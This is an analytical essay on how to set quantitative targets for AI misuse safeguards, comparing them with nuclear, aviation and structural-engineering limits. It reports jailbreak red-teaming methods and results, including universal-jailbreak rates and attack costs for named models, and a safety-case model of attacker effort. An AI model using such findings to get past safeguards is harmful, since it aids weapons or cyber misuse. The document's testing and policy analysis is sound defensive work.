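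Barry Ezell, Detlof von Winterfeldt and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argue that defenders are uncertain about what terrorists will do, and that probability is the usual way to express uncertainty, whether the number comes from intelligence analysts or from a model of the attacker's aims. There are good reasons for this view. JCSS also treats structural failure probabilities as degrees of belief, and a government that must divide a budget between threats has to judge, at least roughly, which are more likely.

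But strengthening a roof doesn't change how much snow falls, whereas adding a safeguard may change what attackers do, so that the belief used to justify it is no longer true. Cox preferred models in which the defender chooses a defence assuming that the attacker will then make the best response to it. In the example, such a model would show that protecting A alone gains nothing. Building one would also require knowing what attackers want and how much they know about each AI model, and developers have little evidence on either.

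How readily real attackers switch models is uncertain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* expects an attacker refused by one model to try others until they find a weak one, give up or attract enough attention to be caught. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at Harvard, likewise expects that any major misuse incident in the near or medium term will almost certainly involve a model without state-of-the-art safeguards. Weaker targets are easy to find. Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. But switching helps an attacker only if the weaker model is capable enough, so strong safeguards on the most capable models can still prevent the attacks that need those models.

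### The design basis threat

In nuclear security, the state writes a design basis threat, which describes the adversary that a nuclear site's protection must defeat, and the operator designs against it without using an estimate of how often attacks will occur. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) relates the idea to the nuclear industry's "design basis", the worst environmental challenges that a system must be able to meet, and notes that the financial sector also uses design basis threats.

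The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations contain the public part of the American version. It describes well-trained attackers who are willing to kill or die, who may have help from an insider, and who may use a vehicle as a bomb. The commission keeps the number of attackers and their exact weapons secret. Its inspectors oversee mock attacks at each nuclear power plant at least once every three years.

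Security engineers often write the risk as

R = P_A × (1 − P_E) × C

where P_A is the probability of an attack, P_E the probability that the protection defeats it, and C the consequences. P_E is itself a product, the chance that guards reach the attackers in time multiplied by the chance that they then win. If those chances are 95% and 90% (invented figures), P_E is about 86% and the attackers succeed about 14% of the time. The engineers can set P_A to 1, which amounts to assuming that the attack happens, and judge the plant by the 14%.

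A safeguard target can take the same conditional form. A hypothetical target might specify a team of two people with biology degrees and no experience of breaking safeguards. They have $5,000, four weeks, ten accounts, any publicly available tool and everything the developer has published about its safeguards. The target would be at most a 1 in 20 chance that such a team finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. A developer can investigate that by hiring such teams. It doesn't need to know how many such teams exist, and the answer stays the same if real attackers go elsewhere. In the example of the two models, A's figure of one in ten is correct however the attackers divide between them.

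Structural codes also contain a conditional target. For ordinary buildings, ASCE 7 aims for at most a 10% chance of collapse if the most severe shaking considered in the design occurs. Engineers can combine this figure with seismologists' estimates of how often each level of shaking occurs to reach ASCE 7-22's target of a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, but AI developers have no equivalent estimates.

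The target therefore leaves out the number of attackers, but the expected harm still depends on it. If one team like the invented pair tries each year, a 1 in 20 chance means one success in 20 years on average. If 100 teams try each year, it means an average of five successes a year. If the number of attackers grows tenfold, a model can still meet its target and cause ten times the harm. Whoever chooses the 1 in 20 needs at least a rough idea of how many attackers there are, though the people who test the safeguard do not.

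A conditional target also doesn't cover attackers stronger than the one it assumes. US nuclear regulations deal with this partly by dividing responsibility. A nuclear operator does not have to provide specific protection against an attack by an enemy of the United States, such as a foreign government, because the armed forces and other agencies are responsible for that. An AI developer that designs safeguards to withstand novices ought to say who, if anyone, is dealing with experienced criminal groups and hostile states.

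The cost of defense can also influence which attacker is chosen. After September 2001, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission strengthened its design basis threat, which describes the attackers that nuclear plants must be able to defend against. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2006 that commission staff had removed some weapons from the draft after the nuclear industry objected to them. In GAO's view, this gave the appearance that the commission had based the changes on what the industry considered feasible to defend against rather than on an assessment of the terrorist threat. An AI company that wrote its own description would face the same temptation with less scrutiny, because it could meet any target by assuming a sufficiently incompetent attacker.

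Bloomfield and Rushby find no modern aircraft accidents caused by a failure to implement the safety requirements. Investigators have traced the accidents to errors in the requirements themselves, and sometimes in the assumptions about the environment behind them. If AI safeguards follow the same pattern, a wrong description of the attacker will do more damage than a slightly inaccurate test. Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise the Seoul commitments, safety pledges that AI companies made in 2024, for focusing on worst cases without explaining how they were chosen. Developers who assume a particular attacker need to explain that choice too.

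### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

No government has published a detailed design basis threat for AI misuse. The nearest equivalent is the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, which the nonprofit FAR.AI published in July 2026 with its first test results. The standard covers help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. It requires developers to have reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered attack of the kinds it lists can reliably make the model give usable help.

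FAR.AI chose the listed attacks because they are widely accessible. Timm and colleagues collected 67 components, mostly adapted from public sources, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. They tested 1,000 attacks that a computer assembled at random, to represent an attacker who has the toolkit but doesn't know what works, and another 500 specified by one experienced red-teamer.

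FAR.AI called an attack universal if it passed three rounds in one of five domains (radiological and nuclear weapons counted as one domain). The attack had to succeed on at least half of 8 harmful requests in the first round and at least half of 24 others in the second. In the last round, FAR.AI tried it on all 72 requests for that domain, and it had to succeed on at least three quarters of them. The results varied widely.

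| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Each expert attack was about 12 times as likely to succeed as a random attack against Grok, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini. The expert mostly exploited the same weak domains that the random attacks had exposed. A low-effort test with an unskilled attacker therefore showed fairly well where these two models were weak, but it greatly underestimated how often an expert would succeed.

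FAR.AI's headline prices, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, are averages. FAR.AI calculated them by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. Timm and colleagues also estimated what an attacker would spend if they stopped at the first reliable jailbreak, and those figures are higher.

| Method of calculation | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
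| FAR.AI's spending per jailbreak found, all domains together | $58 | $278 |
| Attacker who tries each attack on 8 requests and fully tests only the promising ones | $102 to $206 | $307 to $581 |
| Attacker who fully tests every attack | $719 to $954 | about $1,900 to $6,200 |

The ranges in the lower two rows cover four domains and omit biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. The cost of jailbreaking Grok varies by up to a factor of sixteen, depending on the method and how shrewd the attacker is assumed to be, but it is lower than the cost for Gemini in every row. The dollar figures are therefore useful for comparing models, but they are poor estimates of what an attack would actually cost. They also include only the charges for using the model, not tools, replacement accounts or the attacker's time.

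*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok as extracting harmful information in every domain, but in the technical report, $58 is the average cost of a jailbreak that works in at least one domain. Neither the random nor the expert-guided search found a universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, though the expert had found ten on the older Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many weaknesses as Grok 4.3, or more, so an attacker free to choose the domain lost little by avoiding biology.

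Finding no universal jailbreaks in biology is weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, because the AI graders missed a third of the successful biology jailbreaks that human reviewers had identified, compared with about one in nine in cyber. If the biology misses were spread evenly, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The misses cannot have been that even, because the grading did find ten universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.3.

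FAR.AI gives a minimum of about $14,000 for Fable 5 and Sol, and Timm and colleagues give the same minimum for Grok in biology. This figure is a 95% confidence bound that depends on how long the search ran, so it cannot be used to rank the models that passed.

The largest omission from FAR.AI's test is the adaptive attacker. Version 1.0 excludes every method that repeatedly queries a model and adjusts the attack according to the response. Timm and colleagues say that such methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, but that using them across so many attacks and requests would have cost too much, so they left them for later versions. That is understandable for a minimum standard, but the test therefore leaves out an attacker's ability to adapt, which a hazard such as wind lacks. Fable 5 and Sol passed without facing the attacks most likely to defeat them.

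The test covers only chat, not longer agentic tasks. FAR.AI also did not check whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help a criminal. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, similarly objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. The objection is fair, but it applies to all four models, and two of them had no universal jailbreaks of any severity. Anthropic said the findings reflected its sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok, did not respond to a request for comment.

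Gleave, of FAR.AI, took the results as evidence that developers need externally imposed standards. The Minimal Standard could serve as one, and FAR.AI suggests that governments use it when they buy AI systems. It requires defences that other developers already use, much as code committees matched new designs to buildings that society had accepted. Developers therefore can't easily call the standard unachievable, but even the best current safeguards may not be good enough.

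Gray Swan fills part of the gap with public contests, which collect adaptive attacks and have paid participants more than $1 million. It then replays these attacks to test new models. For biological weapons, a single attempt had a 6.2% chance of breaking Gemini 4 Neon and a 2.9% chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Replayed attacks don't adapt to the new model, so only the live contests include attackers who respond to the model they are attacking.

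### Revising the attacker

Building-code committees redraw load maps when new weather data arrive. The description of an attacker will need revision more often, because attack tools improve within months and attackers share them. FAR.AI gives its standard a version number for this reason and plans to revise it as attacks and defences change. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that developers report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge and specify how requirements tighten as a model gives more help with biology.

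Some revisions to the attacker description could follow rules agreed in advance. A new automated attack that outperforms the tools in the description should go into the next version, or into an immediate amendment if it is already public. A budget in dollars also needs regular adjustment. If the price of model use halved every year, $5,000 would buy eight times as many attempts after three years, so an unchanged description would unintentionally describe a much stronger attacker.

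When testers adopt a new attacker, they should keep the old one for a while and run both on the same model. This separates a better safeguard from a weaker attack, just as recalculating an old building under a new snow map separates a change in the weather data from a change in the building. Davies reports a rise from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, but if the testers also improved in that time, the safeguards improved by more than those figures suggest.

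When the definition of the attacker is revised, it should also apply to models already in service, with a deadline for meeting the target again. A new load map mainly affects new buildings because strengthening old ones is expensive, but updating a classifier is much cheaper. Anthropic, for example, retrained Fable 5's biology classifier about two months after the model's launch, without changing the underlying model.

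Open-weight models are an exception. The developer cannot update copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs a copy can leave out the classifiers. The description of the attacker written at release must therefore cover the tools that attackers will have for as long as the model remains useful to them.

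## From a tolerable level of harm to a permitted miss rate

Once a developer has described the attacker, it must decide how often that attacker may get past the safeguards. It could pick a rate by judgment, like the invented 1 in 20 for the two biologists, or start from the amount of harm society will tolerate and work back to a rate, as aviation regulators did for aircraft systems.

### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

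*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reports that the US Federal Aviation Administration limits the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. European guidance on the equivalent rule explains where the figure comes from. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight-hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million per flight-hour for all system failures together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically, and divided the limit equally among them, which gives one in a billion for each.

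The accident rate and the share due to aircraft systems came from records, which AI developers lack for catastrophic misuse. The figure of 100 ways to fail is a convention that lets an engineer check one system without analysing the whole aircraft. An AI developer would need a similar convention to divide an overall limit between harms such as biological weapons and cyberattacks.

Regulators can also merge such shares. American rules for rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. They now set a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, so a launch can pose more danger from debris if it poses less from gas.

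The UK's nuclear regulator calls a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" if it is above 1 in 10,000 for each year that a plant operates, and "broadly acceptable" if it is below 1 in a million. Between these limits, operators usually have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Cost cannot justify a risk above the upper limit, whereas it affects the answer at every level of risk in the economic optimisation behind some structural targets.

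### Arguments about risk thresholds for AI

A risk threshold for AI would set the maximum acceptable likelihood of a given amount of harm. Koessler and her co-authors at GovAI give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

They see three advantages in such a rule. It addresses harm itself, so it does not penalise a model for abilities that turn out to be harmless. It can limit biological and cyber risks in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps a company divide its safety budget between them. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide after testing that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

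Koessler and colleagues' main objection to a fixed limit on risk is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents to learn from, and nobody has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments hold the intelligence on attackers. A fixed limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors to estimate each step of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen or releasing it, so that no single assessor controls the total estimate.

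"Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" concludes that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and should base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Evaluators can test for an ability more reliably than they can estimate a risk.

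But a capability threshold only determines when a model needs stronger safeguards, not how strong they must be. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* asks what developers should measure about their safeguards and what thresholds they can set on those measurements for a given level of risk. Its proposed answer is an example safety case by Clymer and colleagues at AISI, Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), MATS (a research training programme) and MIT.

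### From red-team effort to expected harm

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, T is the limit on the expected harm the model may add each year. The hypothetical developer first has to turn its own qualitative risk levels, such as "high", into numbers. Clymer and colleagues don't propose a value for T.

To measure the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represent one route to harm, and each member of a red team tries to get them answered. The developer scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). This gives an effort curve for each red-teamer, showing how many requests they got answered within a given amount of time.

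Constant account bans would slow the red team and make the results erratic. The developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when they would have lost one, and adds the time an attacker would need to replace it. A separate team estimates that time by trying to get around the identity checks. The developer then combines the curves and extends them beyond the length of the test.

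The next step is to convert this effort into a chance of causing harm. Experts estimate a time-cost curve, which gives an attacker's chance of success after a given amount of work, first without AI and then with an unrestricted model. Safeguards stretch the curve for the unrestricted model, because the attacker has to spend extra time evading them:

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unrestricted(r/Q)

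Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number that an attacker with an unrestricted model completes in a day, and E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. If an attacker needs 100 requests at 5 a day, the work takes 20 days with an unrestricted model. If evading the safeguards takes another 30 days, the attacker needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success.

Many attackers would give up before then. Experts therefore also estimate attackers' "willingness to pay", meaning how many would persist for 20 days, 50 days or longer. Combining this with the time-cost curve gives an average chance of success per attempt. The yearly uplift is

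U = a × D × (average success with the safeguarded model − average success without AI)

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the expected damage from a successful one.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that an attacker who completes the work has a 2% chance of success and one who gives up has no chance.

| Help available | Days of work needed | Attackers who persist that long | Success per attempt |
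|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 5% | 0.1% |
| Unrestricted model | 20 | 50% | 1% |
| Safeguarded model | 50 | 10% | 0.2% |

With 20 attempts a year, the unrestricted model would add 20 × 0.9% = 0.18 successful attacks a year, or one every five or six years. The safeguarded model would add 20 × 0.1% = 0.02. If T is 0.01 added successes a year, the safeguards remove almost 90% of the added risk, but the remaining risk is still twice the limit. The developer would have to improve the safeguards before releasing the model.

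### The duty to respond before T is crossed

An estimate made before release can quickly go out of date because many more people start looking for jailbreaks once the model is out. In the safety case, the red team therefore keeps working after release. It watches social media for new methods and may buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. The developer uses the team's findings to update its forecast, which covers the next month to match the month allowed for repairs.

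Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month would be soon enough by simulating a universal jailbreak that suddenly made the safeguards useless while attackers were at different stages of their projects. With their example inputs, the yearly risk took three months to reach T, because attackers needed time to use the extra help. A month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause a disaster within days, and they leave such fast threats as an open question.

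In the invented example, a month might be too long. An attacker with unrestricted help needs only 20 days, so some could finish before the developer responded. If every attempt under way in that month got the full benefit, the month would add 0.18/12 = 0.015 successes, which is more than the whole year's allowance. The true figure would be lower, since many attackers would still be partway through when the developer closed the gap. The target therefore has to include response time, because a safeguard that rarely fails but takes months to repair can do more harm than one that fails more often and is fixed in a day.

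### Working backwards to a failure rate

The same calculation can run in reverse, from T to the safeguard. Suppose that a safeguard either holds, which leaves the attacker no better off than without AI, or fails, which gives as much help as an unrestricted model. If it fails in a share f of attempts, the limit is

a × f × (p₁ − p₀) ≤ T

where p₁ is the chance of success with unrestricted help and p₀ the chance without AI. The largest permitted failure rate is therefore

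f = T / [a × (p₁ − p₀)]

With the inputs above, f = 0.01/(20 × 0.009), or about 5.6%. The safeguards may fail for at most about one attempt in 18.

A developer could also state this limit as a delay. The success rate per attempt may rise from 0.1% to at most 0.15%, so no more than 7.5% of attackers may persist to the end. If the share who persist falls steadily from 10% when the work takes 50 days to 5% when it takes 100, the work has to take at least 75 days. Evading the safeguards must then take an attacker 55 days instead of 30. A red team can investigate a 55-day delay far more directly than a limit of 0.01 successful attacks a year.

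The result depends on inputs that nobody knows well.

| Attempts a year | Success without AI | Success with unrestricted help | Permitted failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 1% | 5.6% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.56% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 5% | 1.0% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 5% | 0.10% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 100% |

In the last row, the model could go on sale without safeguards. In the fourth, the safeguards can be allowed to fail only once in 1,000 attempts. Experts who agreed on T and on every step of the method could still defend either answer, because too few people have attempted such attacks to establish how many will try or how many would succeed.

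Choosing T also requires an estimate of how many people a successful attack would kill. An allowance of 0.01 successes a year means ten expected deaths a year if an attack kills 1,000 people, and 1,000 if it kills 100,000. A government that set its limit in deaths would have to divide that limit by the estimated deaths per attack to get T, and the estimate might be wrong by a factor of 100.

Averaging over the uncertainty makes the target stricter. Suppose experts think that 2, 20 and 200 attempts a year are equally likely. The middle value gives a permitted failure rate of 5.6%. But expected harm depends on the mean number of attempts, which is 74, and that gives a rate of 1.5%. A developer who used the middle value would allow almost four times the tolerable expected harm, because the chance of 200 attempts raises the mean far more than the chance of 2 lowers it.

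Converting a failure rate per attempt into a miss rate per request requires another assumption, about how many answers the attacker needs. Suppose an attacker makes 100 requests in one attempt, and each has the same independent probability of getting past the safeguards. If the attacker needs only one answer, a limit of 5.6% per attempt allows a miss rate of about 0.06% per request. If the attacker needs answers to ten different questions and can try each one ten times, the permitted miss rate is about 13%, more than 200 times higher. Adopting the higher figure would be reckless, because a jailbreak that works on one question often works on the other nine. The failure rate per attempt is therefore a better target, even though it takes longer to test.

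Clymer and colleagues call their version a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They list six simplifying assumptions, such as a fixed number of attempts a year and attackers who make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. They concede that some are false but say that developers can make all of them conservative, for example by assuming more attempts than they expect. Being cautious about everything at once could make the target much too strict, because the margins multiply. If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage are each set ten times too high, the permitted failure rate comes out 1,000 times too low. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations would "cry wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

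### What developers and lawmakers have set so far

Most published thresholds concern capabilities. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of California, Berkeley, compares those that AI companies have set for cyberattacks. Many depend on words the companies do not define, such as "meaningful" or "significant", but a few contain numbers. The AI company Magic refers to a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new software flaws or breaking into critical infrastructure. OpenAI's 2023 draft framework proposed a doubling of operators' productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped this for unknown reasons.

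Even a precise capability threshold does not set a limit on risk. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes capability scores as inputs to a risk model rather than its output. In the formula for f, they help to estimate p₁, but not how many people will attempt an attack or how much damage it would do.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the nonprofit SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Meta scored highest on defining how much risk it would tolerate, with 22%, followed by OpenAI with 16% and xAI with 13%. No company stated what probability it would accept for a given severity of harm.

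No company scored above 10% for measurable thresholds on its safeguards against misuse. That seems harsh on xAI, since testers can at least check its limit of one answer per 20 harmful requests. But Stelling and colleagues also found that no company had justified in advance why meeting its thresholds would keep the remaining risk tolerable. Without such a justification, 1 in 20 could be far too lax or needlessly strict. The scores cover what companies have written down, so internal practice could be better or worse. SaferAI also helped write one of the scored frameworks, G42's, and the Emirati company came third overall.

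Laws that refer to catastrophic harm have the same gap. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) defines a catastrophic risk by the damage from a single incident. Its definition resembles those of two developers.

| Source | How severe the harm must be | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage | None; the risk must be "foreseeable and material" |
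| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism | None |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |

Deriving a permitted failure rate requires a maximum acceptable probability as well as a severity. Two developers could define a severe event the same way, yet one could accept a 1 in 10 chance of it each year and the other 1 in a million. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each breach of a framework, but it doesn't set a maximum probability that the frameworks must meet.

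The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, goes somewhat further. Signatories have to apply criteria for accepting risk and include a safety margin, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026). The margin covers problems such as tests that fail to bring out a model's full abilities and safeguards that users circumvent. The Code's examples of risk estimates include a range of probabilities paired with a range of damage in euros, which is the kind of estimate that a value of T would require. But they also include a rating such as "moderate", so a company can comply without committing to a number. Ziosi and colleagues also found that companies' capability thresholds often lack the safety margin.

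### Whether uncertain estimates should decide

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment on draft NIST guidance, Schuett, Williams and colleagues argue that a comparison of risk estimates with risk thresholds should not determine whether a developer releases a model, and that the guidance should also allow for capability thresholds. The table of permitted failure rates supports this advice. Schuett and Anderljung also co-wrote the 2024 paper with Koessler, so the two documents largely express the same view.

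Jackson and colleagues want to improve the estimates instead. They propose Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows, where each variable has a probability that depends on those pointing to it. Take a small invented network for phishing, in which an AI model writes emails that trick people into giving up passwords. If an email is of expert quality, 20% of recipients fall for it. Otherwise 5% do. Experts think that the model writes expert-quality emails 60% of the time, so the overall success rate is

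0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 5% = 14%

The experts' opinion can count as a number of observations that depends on how confident they are. Suppose it counts as 10, and testers then judge 27 of 30 emails from the model to be of expert quality. The new estimate is (6 + 27)/(10 + 30) = 82.5%, which raises the success rate to about 17%. A developer could update the estimate this way after each test and see how close the risk is to a threshold. The network also shows which assumption caused the change, so a critic can dispute that assumption instead of the whole estimate.

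Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-enabled attacks are often missing, and that a network goes out of date unless somebody maintains both its structure and its numbers. Leaving out an important arrow can distort the results more than getting a probability wrong. For example, more criminals will take up phishing if it becomes more profitable, and companies will spend more on defence if losses grow. A network that holds the number of attackers and the quality of defences constant would miss both effects, even if the experts had estimated everything else carefully.

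Nuclear regulators once faced a similar choice. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study, the first full attempt to compute the probability of severe reactor accidents. Critics disputed its numbers, and in January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the study's summary. But the study had found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks designers had focused on. In March 1979 a stuck valve and operator errors led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

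The estimates thus helped engineers find where the risk lay before anyone could trust them as a pass mark. The same is probably true of AI misuse, although nuclear engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, and attackers, unlike faulty parts, look for the weakest target. In the formula for f, a tenfold error in the number of attackers matters as much as a tenfold error in the safeguard's failure rate, but a developer has measured only the failure rate. It should not release a model merely because one set of guesses gives a permitted failure rate of 25%. But if its safeguards fail to meet even the limit that optimistic guesses give, it has a strong reason to hold the model back.

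Touzet and colleagues surveyed nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed requirements that apply whatever the estimate. An AI developer could likewise pair an estimate of yearly harm with a rule requiring it to suspend access within a day of confirming a universal jailbreak for biological weapons. Stronger guarantees are hard to give for current AI systems because developers cannot trace a system's behaviour back to a design the way engineers can with a reactor.

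### Total risk or added risk

T can limit either the total risk of an attack or only the risk a model adds. In the worked example, 20 attempts a year with a 0.1% chance of success produce 0.02 successful attacks a year without any AI. Even withdrawing the model would not meet a limit of 0.01 on the total. For dangers that existed before AI, Koessler and colleagues therefore usually prefer to limit the added risk. They would state that limit in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

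Added risk is measured against a baseline, and the choice of baseline can change the permitted failure rate as much as the number of attackers does. Suppose a rival's poorly protected model already gives attackers a 0.8% chance of success. Unrestricted help from a new model then adds only 0.2 percentage points, and the permitted failure rate rises from 5.6% to 25%. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies that count their rivals' models in the baseline might each behave recklessly, partly because they expect the others to.

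Comparing each model with its predecessor has a similar flaw. If each new model may add 0.01 successful attacks a year to the previous level, ten releases can add 0.1 without any release breaking the limit. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They found that developers use several baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and their competitors' models. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available before capable AI models existed, would prevent these increases from adding up unnoticed. The limit would also become harder to meet each year if other companies' models kept improving, but that is a reason to regulate those models too.

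A limit for each model also does not account for attackers who try several models. Suppose that ten companies each meet the 5.6% target, that their safeguards fail independently, and that an attacker tries all ten models. The chance that at least one safeguard fails is 1 − 0.944¹⁰, or about 44%. To keep the overall chance at 5.6%, each company's safeguards would have to fail no more than about 0.57% of the time. A company acting alone cannot know its share of an industry-wide limit, because that share depends on how many other capable models attackers can reach.

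### Who should set T

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate choice to set T. A company that sets its own T decides how much risk other people must bear from a product whose profits it keeps. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. Touzet and colleagues outline one way to do this for AI, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with a limit set beforehand.

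Regulators have no agreed figure to copy. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which acceptable frequencies for an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and the country. Since f is proportional to T, moving from one end of that range to the other would change the permitted failure rate by a factor of 100,000.

Regulators also can't easily derive T from the benefits of AI. Maritime regulators took the ratio of risk to benefit in aviation, measuring benefit by company revenue, and applied it to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI because much of its value, such as scientific discoveries, may never appear in a developer's revenue. Jackson and colleagues say that defining intolerable risk is a societal challenge rather than a statistical one, and note that people exposed to a risk they didn't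 choose often have little power to influence it.

Governments are also better placed to set the target because their intelligence agencies know more than any developer about how many people might attempt an attack. A government could choose T, estimate the number of attempts in secret, and publish only the type of attacker that safeguards must withstand and the failure rate they must meet. Developers would then have to show that their safeguards meet that rate, but would not have to estimate the number of attempts. Outsiders could not check the secret part of the calculation, so they would need some other assurance that officials had not chosen the figures to suit industry or to keep a rival's product off the market. A legislative committee with access to the calculation could review it, for example.

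## Setting a limit on false refusals

A developer could meet any limit on missed harm by refusing every request, so it also needs a limit on false refusals to protect legitimate users. Structural codes also set limits on two kinds of failure, and they allow a much higher probability of losing normal use than of collapse.

### How far the comparison with serviceability holds

JCSS gives one-year targets for irreversible serviceability failures, such as permanent cracks. Like its targets for collapse, they depend on the relative cost of safety.

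| Relative cost of safety | One-year β | Permitted failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 1.3 | about 10% |
| Normal | 1.7 | about 5% |
| Small | 2.3 | about 1% |

The 5% probability permitted at normal cost is about 5,000 times the probability permitted for the collapse of an ordinary office building. JCSS lets designers vary the index by about 0.3, which changes the 5% to anywhere from 2% to 8%. It gives no general values for reversible failures. Targets in other codes can differ by an order of magnitude or more. The European target for irreversible damage is about 7% over 50 years, or roughly 0.14% a year, more than 30 times stricter than 5%.

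JCSS can set such loose targets for serviceability failures because, by its definition, they do not kill or injure anyone. Most false refusals fit that definition. A student whose biology question is refused can look up the answer elsewhere. But if a safeguard refuses to help a hospital's security team while intruders are encrypting patient records, people may be hurt. A doctor who gets no answer about a rare drug interaction may make a worse decision. Under the JCSS definition, those refusals count as ultimate failures.

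Lowering a classifier's threshold catches more harmful requests but also refuses more legitimate ones. Some false refusals are therefore a consequence of catching harm, and a developer can't choose a limit for either false refusals or missed harmful requests without considering the other. The two limits of a structure usually don't conflict in this way. A deeper beam, for example, is both stronger and stiffer, so it reduces the risk of both collapse and sagging.

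The units also differ, since the JCSS figures apply to one structure for one year, whereas developers usually report refusals per request. A person who makes 2,000 legitimate requests a year, each with a 0.05% chance of refusal, has a 63% chance of at least one refusal a year. Cutting this to 5% would require a refusal rate of about 1 in 39,000, which is far too strict if the usual remedy is a minute spent rephrasing the question. The structural numbers are therefore unsuitable for refusals. However, JCSS notes that serviceability targets can come from decision analysis, which weighs how bad each outcome would be, and developers can use that method for refusals.

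### A blocking rule from costs

Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, C_R the cost of a false refusal and C_M the cost of a missed harm. A classifier examines a request and finds some pattern x. The likelihood ratio L compares how often that pattern occurs in the two kinds of request:

L = P(x if harmful) / P(x if legitimate)

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the request is harmful are L × π/(1 − π). Blocking a legitimate request costs C_R, and answering a harmful one costs C_M. Blocking is therefore cheaper on average when the odds of harm, multiplied by C_M, exceed C_R, which is the case when

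L > (1 − π)/π × C_R/C_M

If one request in a million is harmful and missing a harmful request is 100,000 times as bad as a false refusal (both figures are invented), the cut-off is 999,999/100,000, or about 10. The classifier should block any request whose pattern is more than ten times as common among harmful requests as among legitimate ones.

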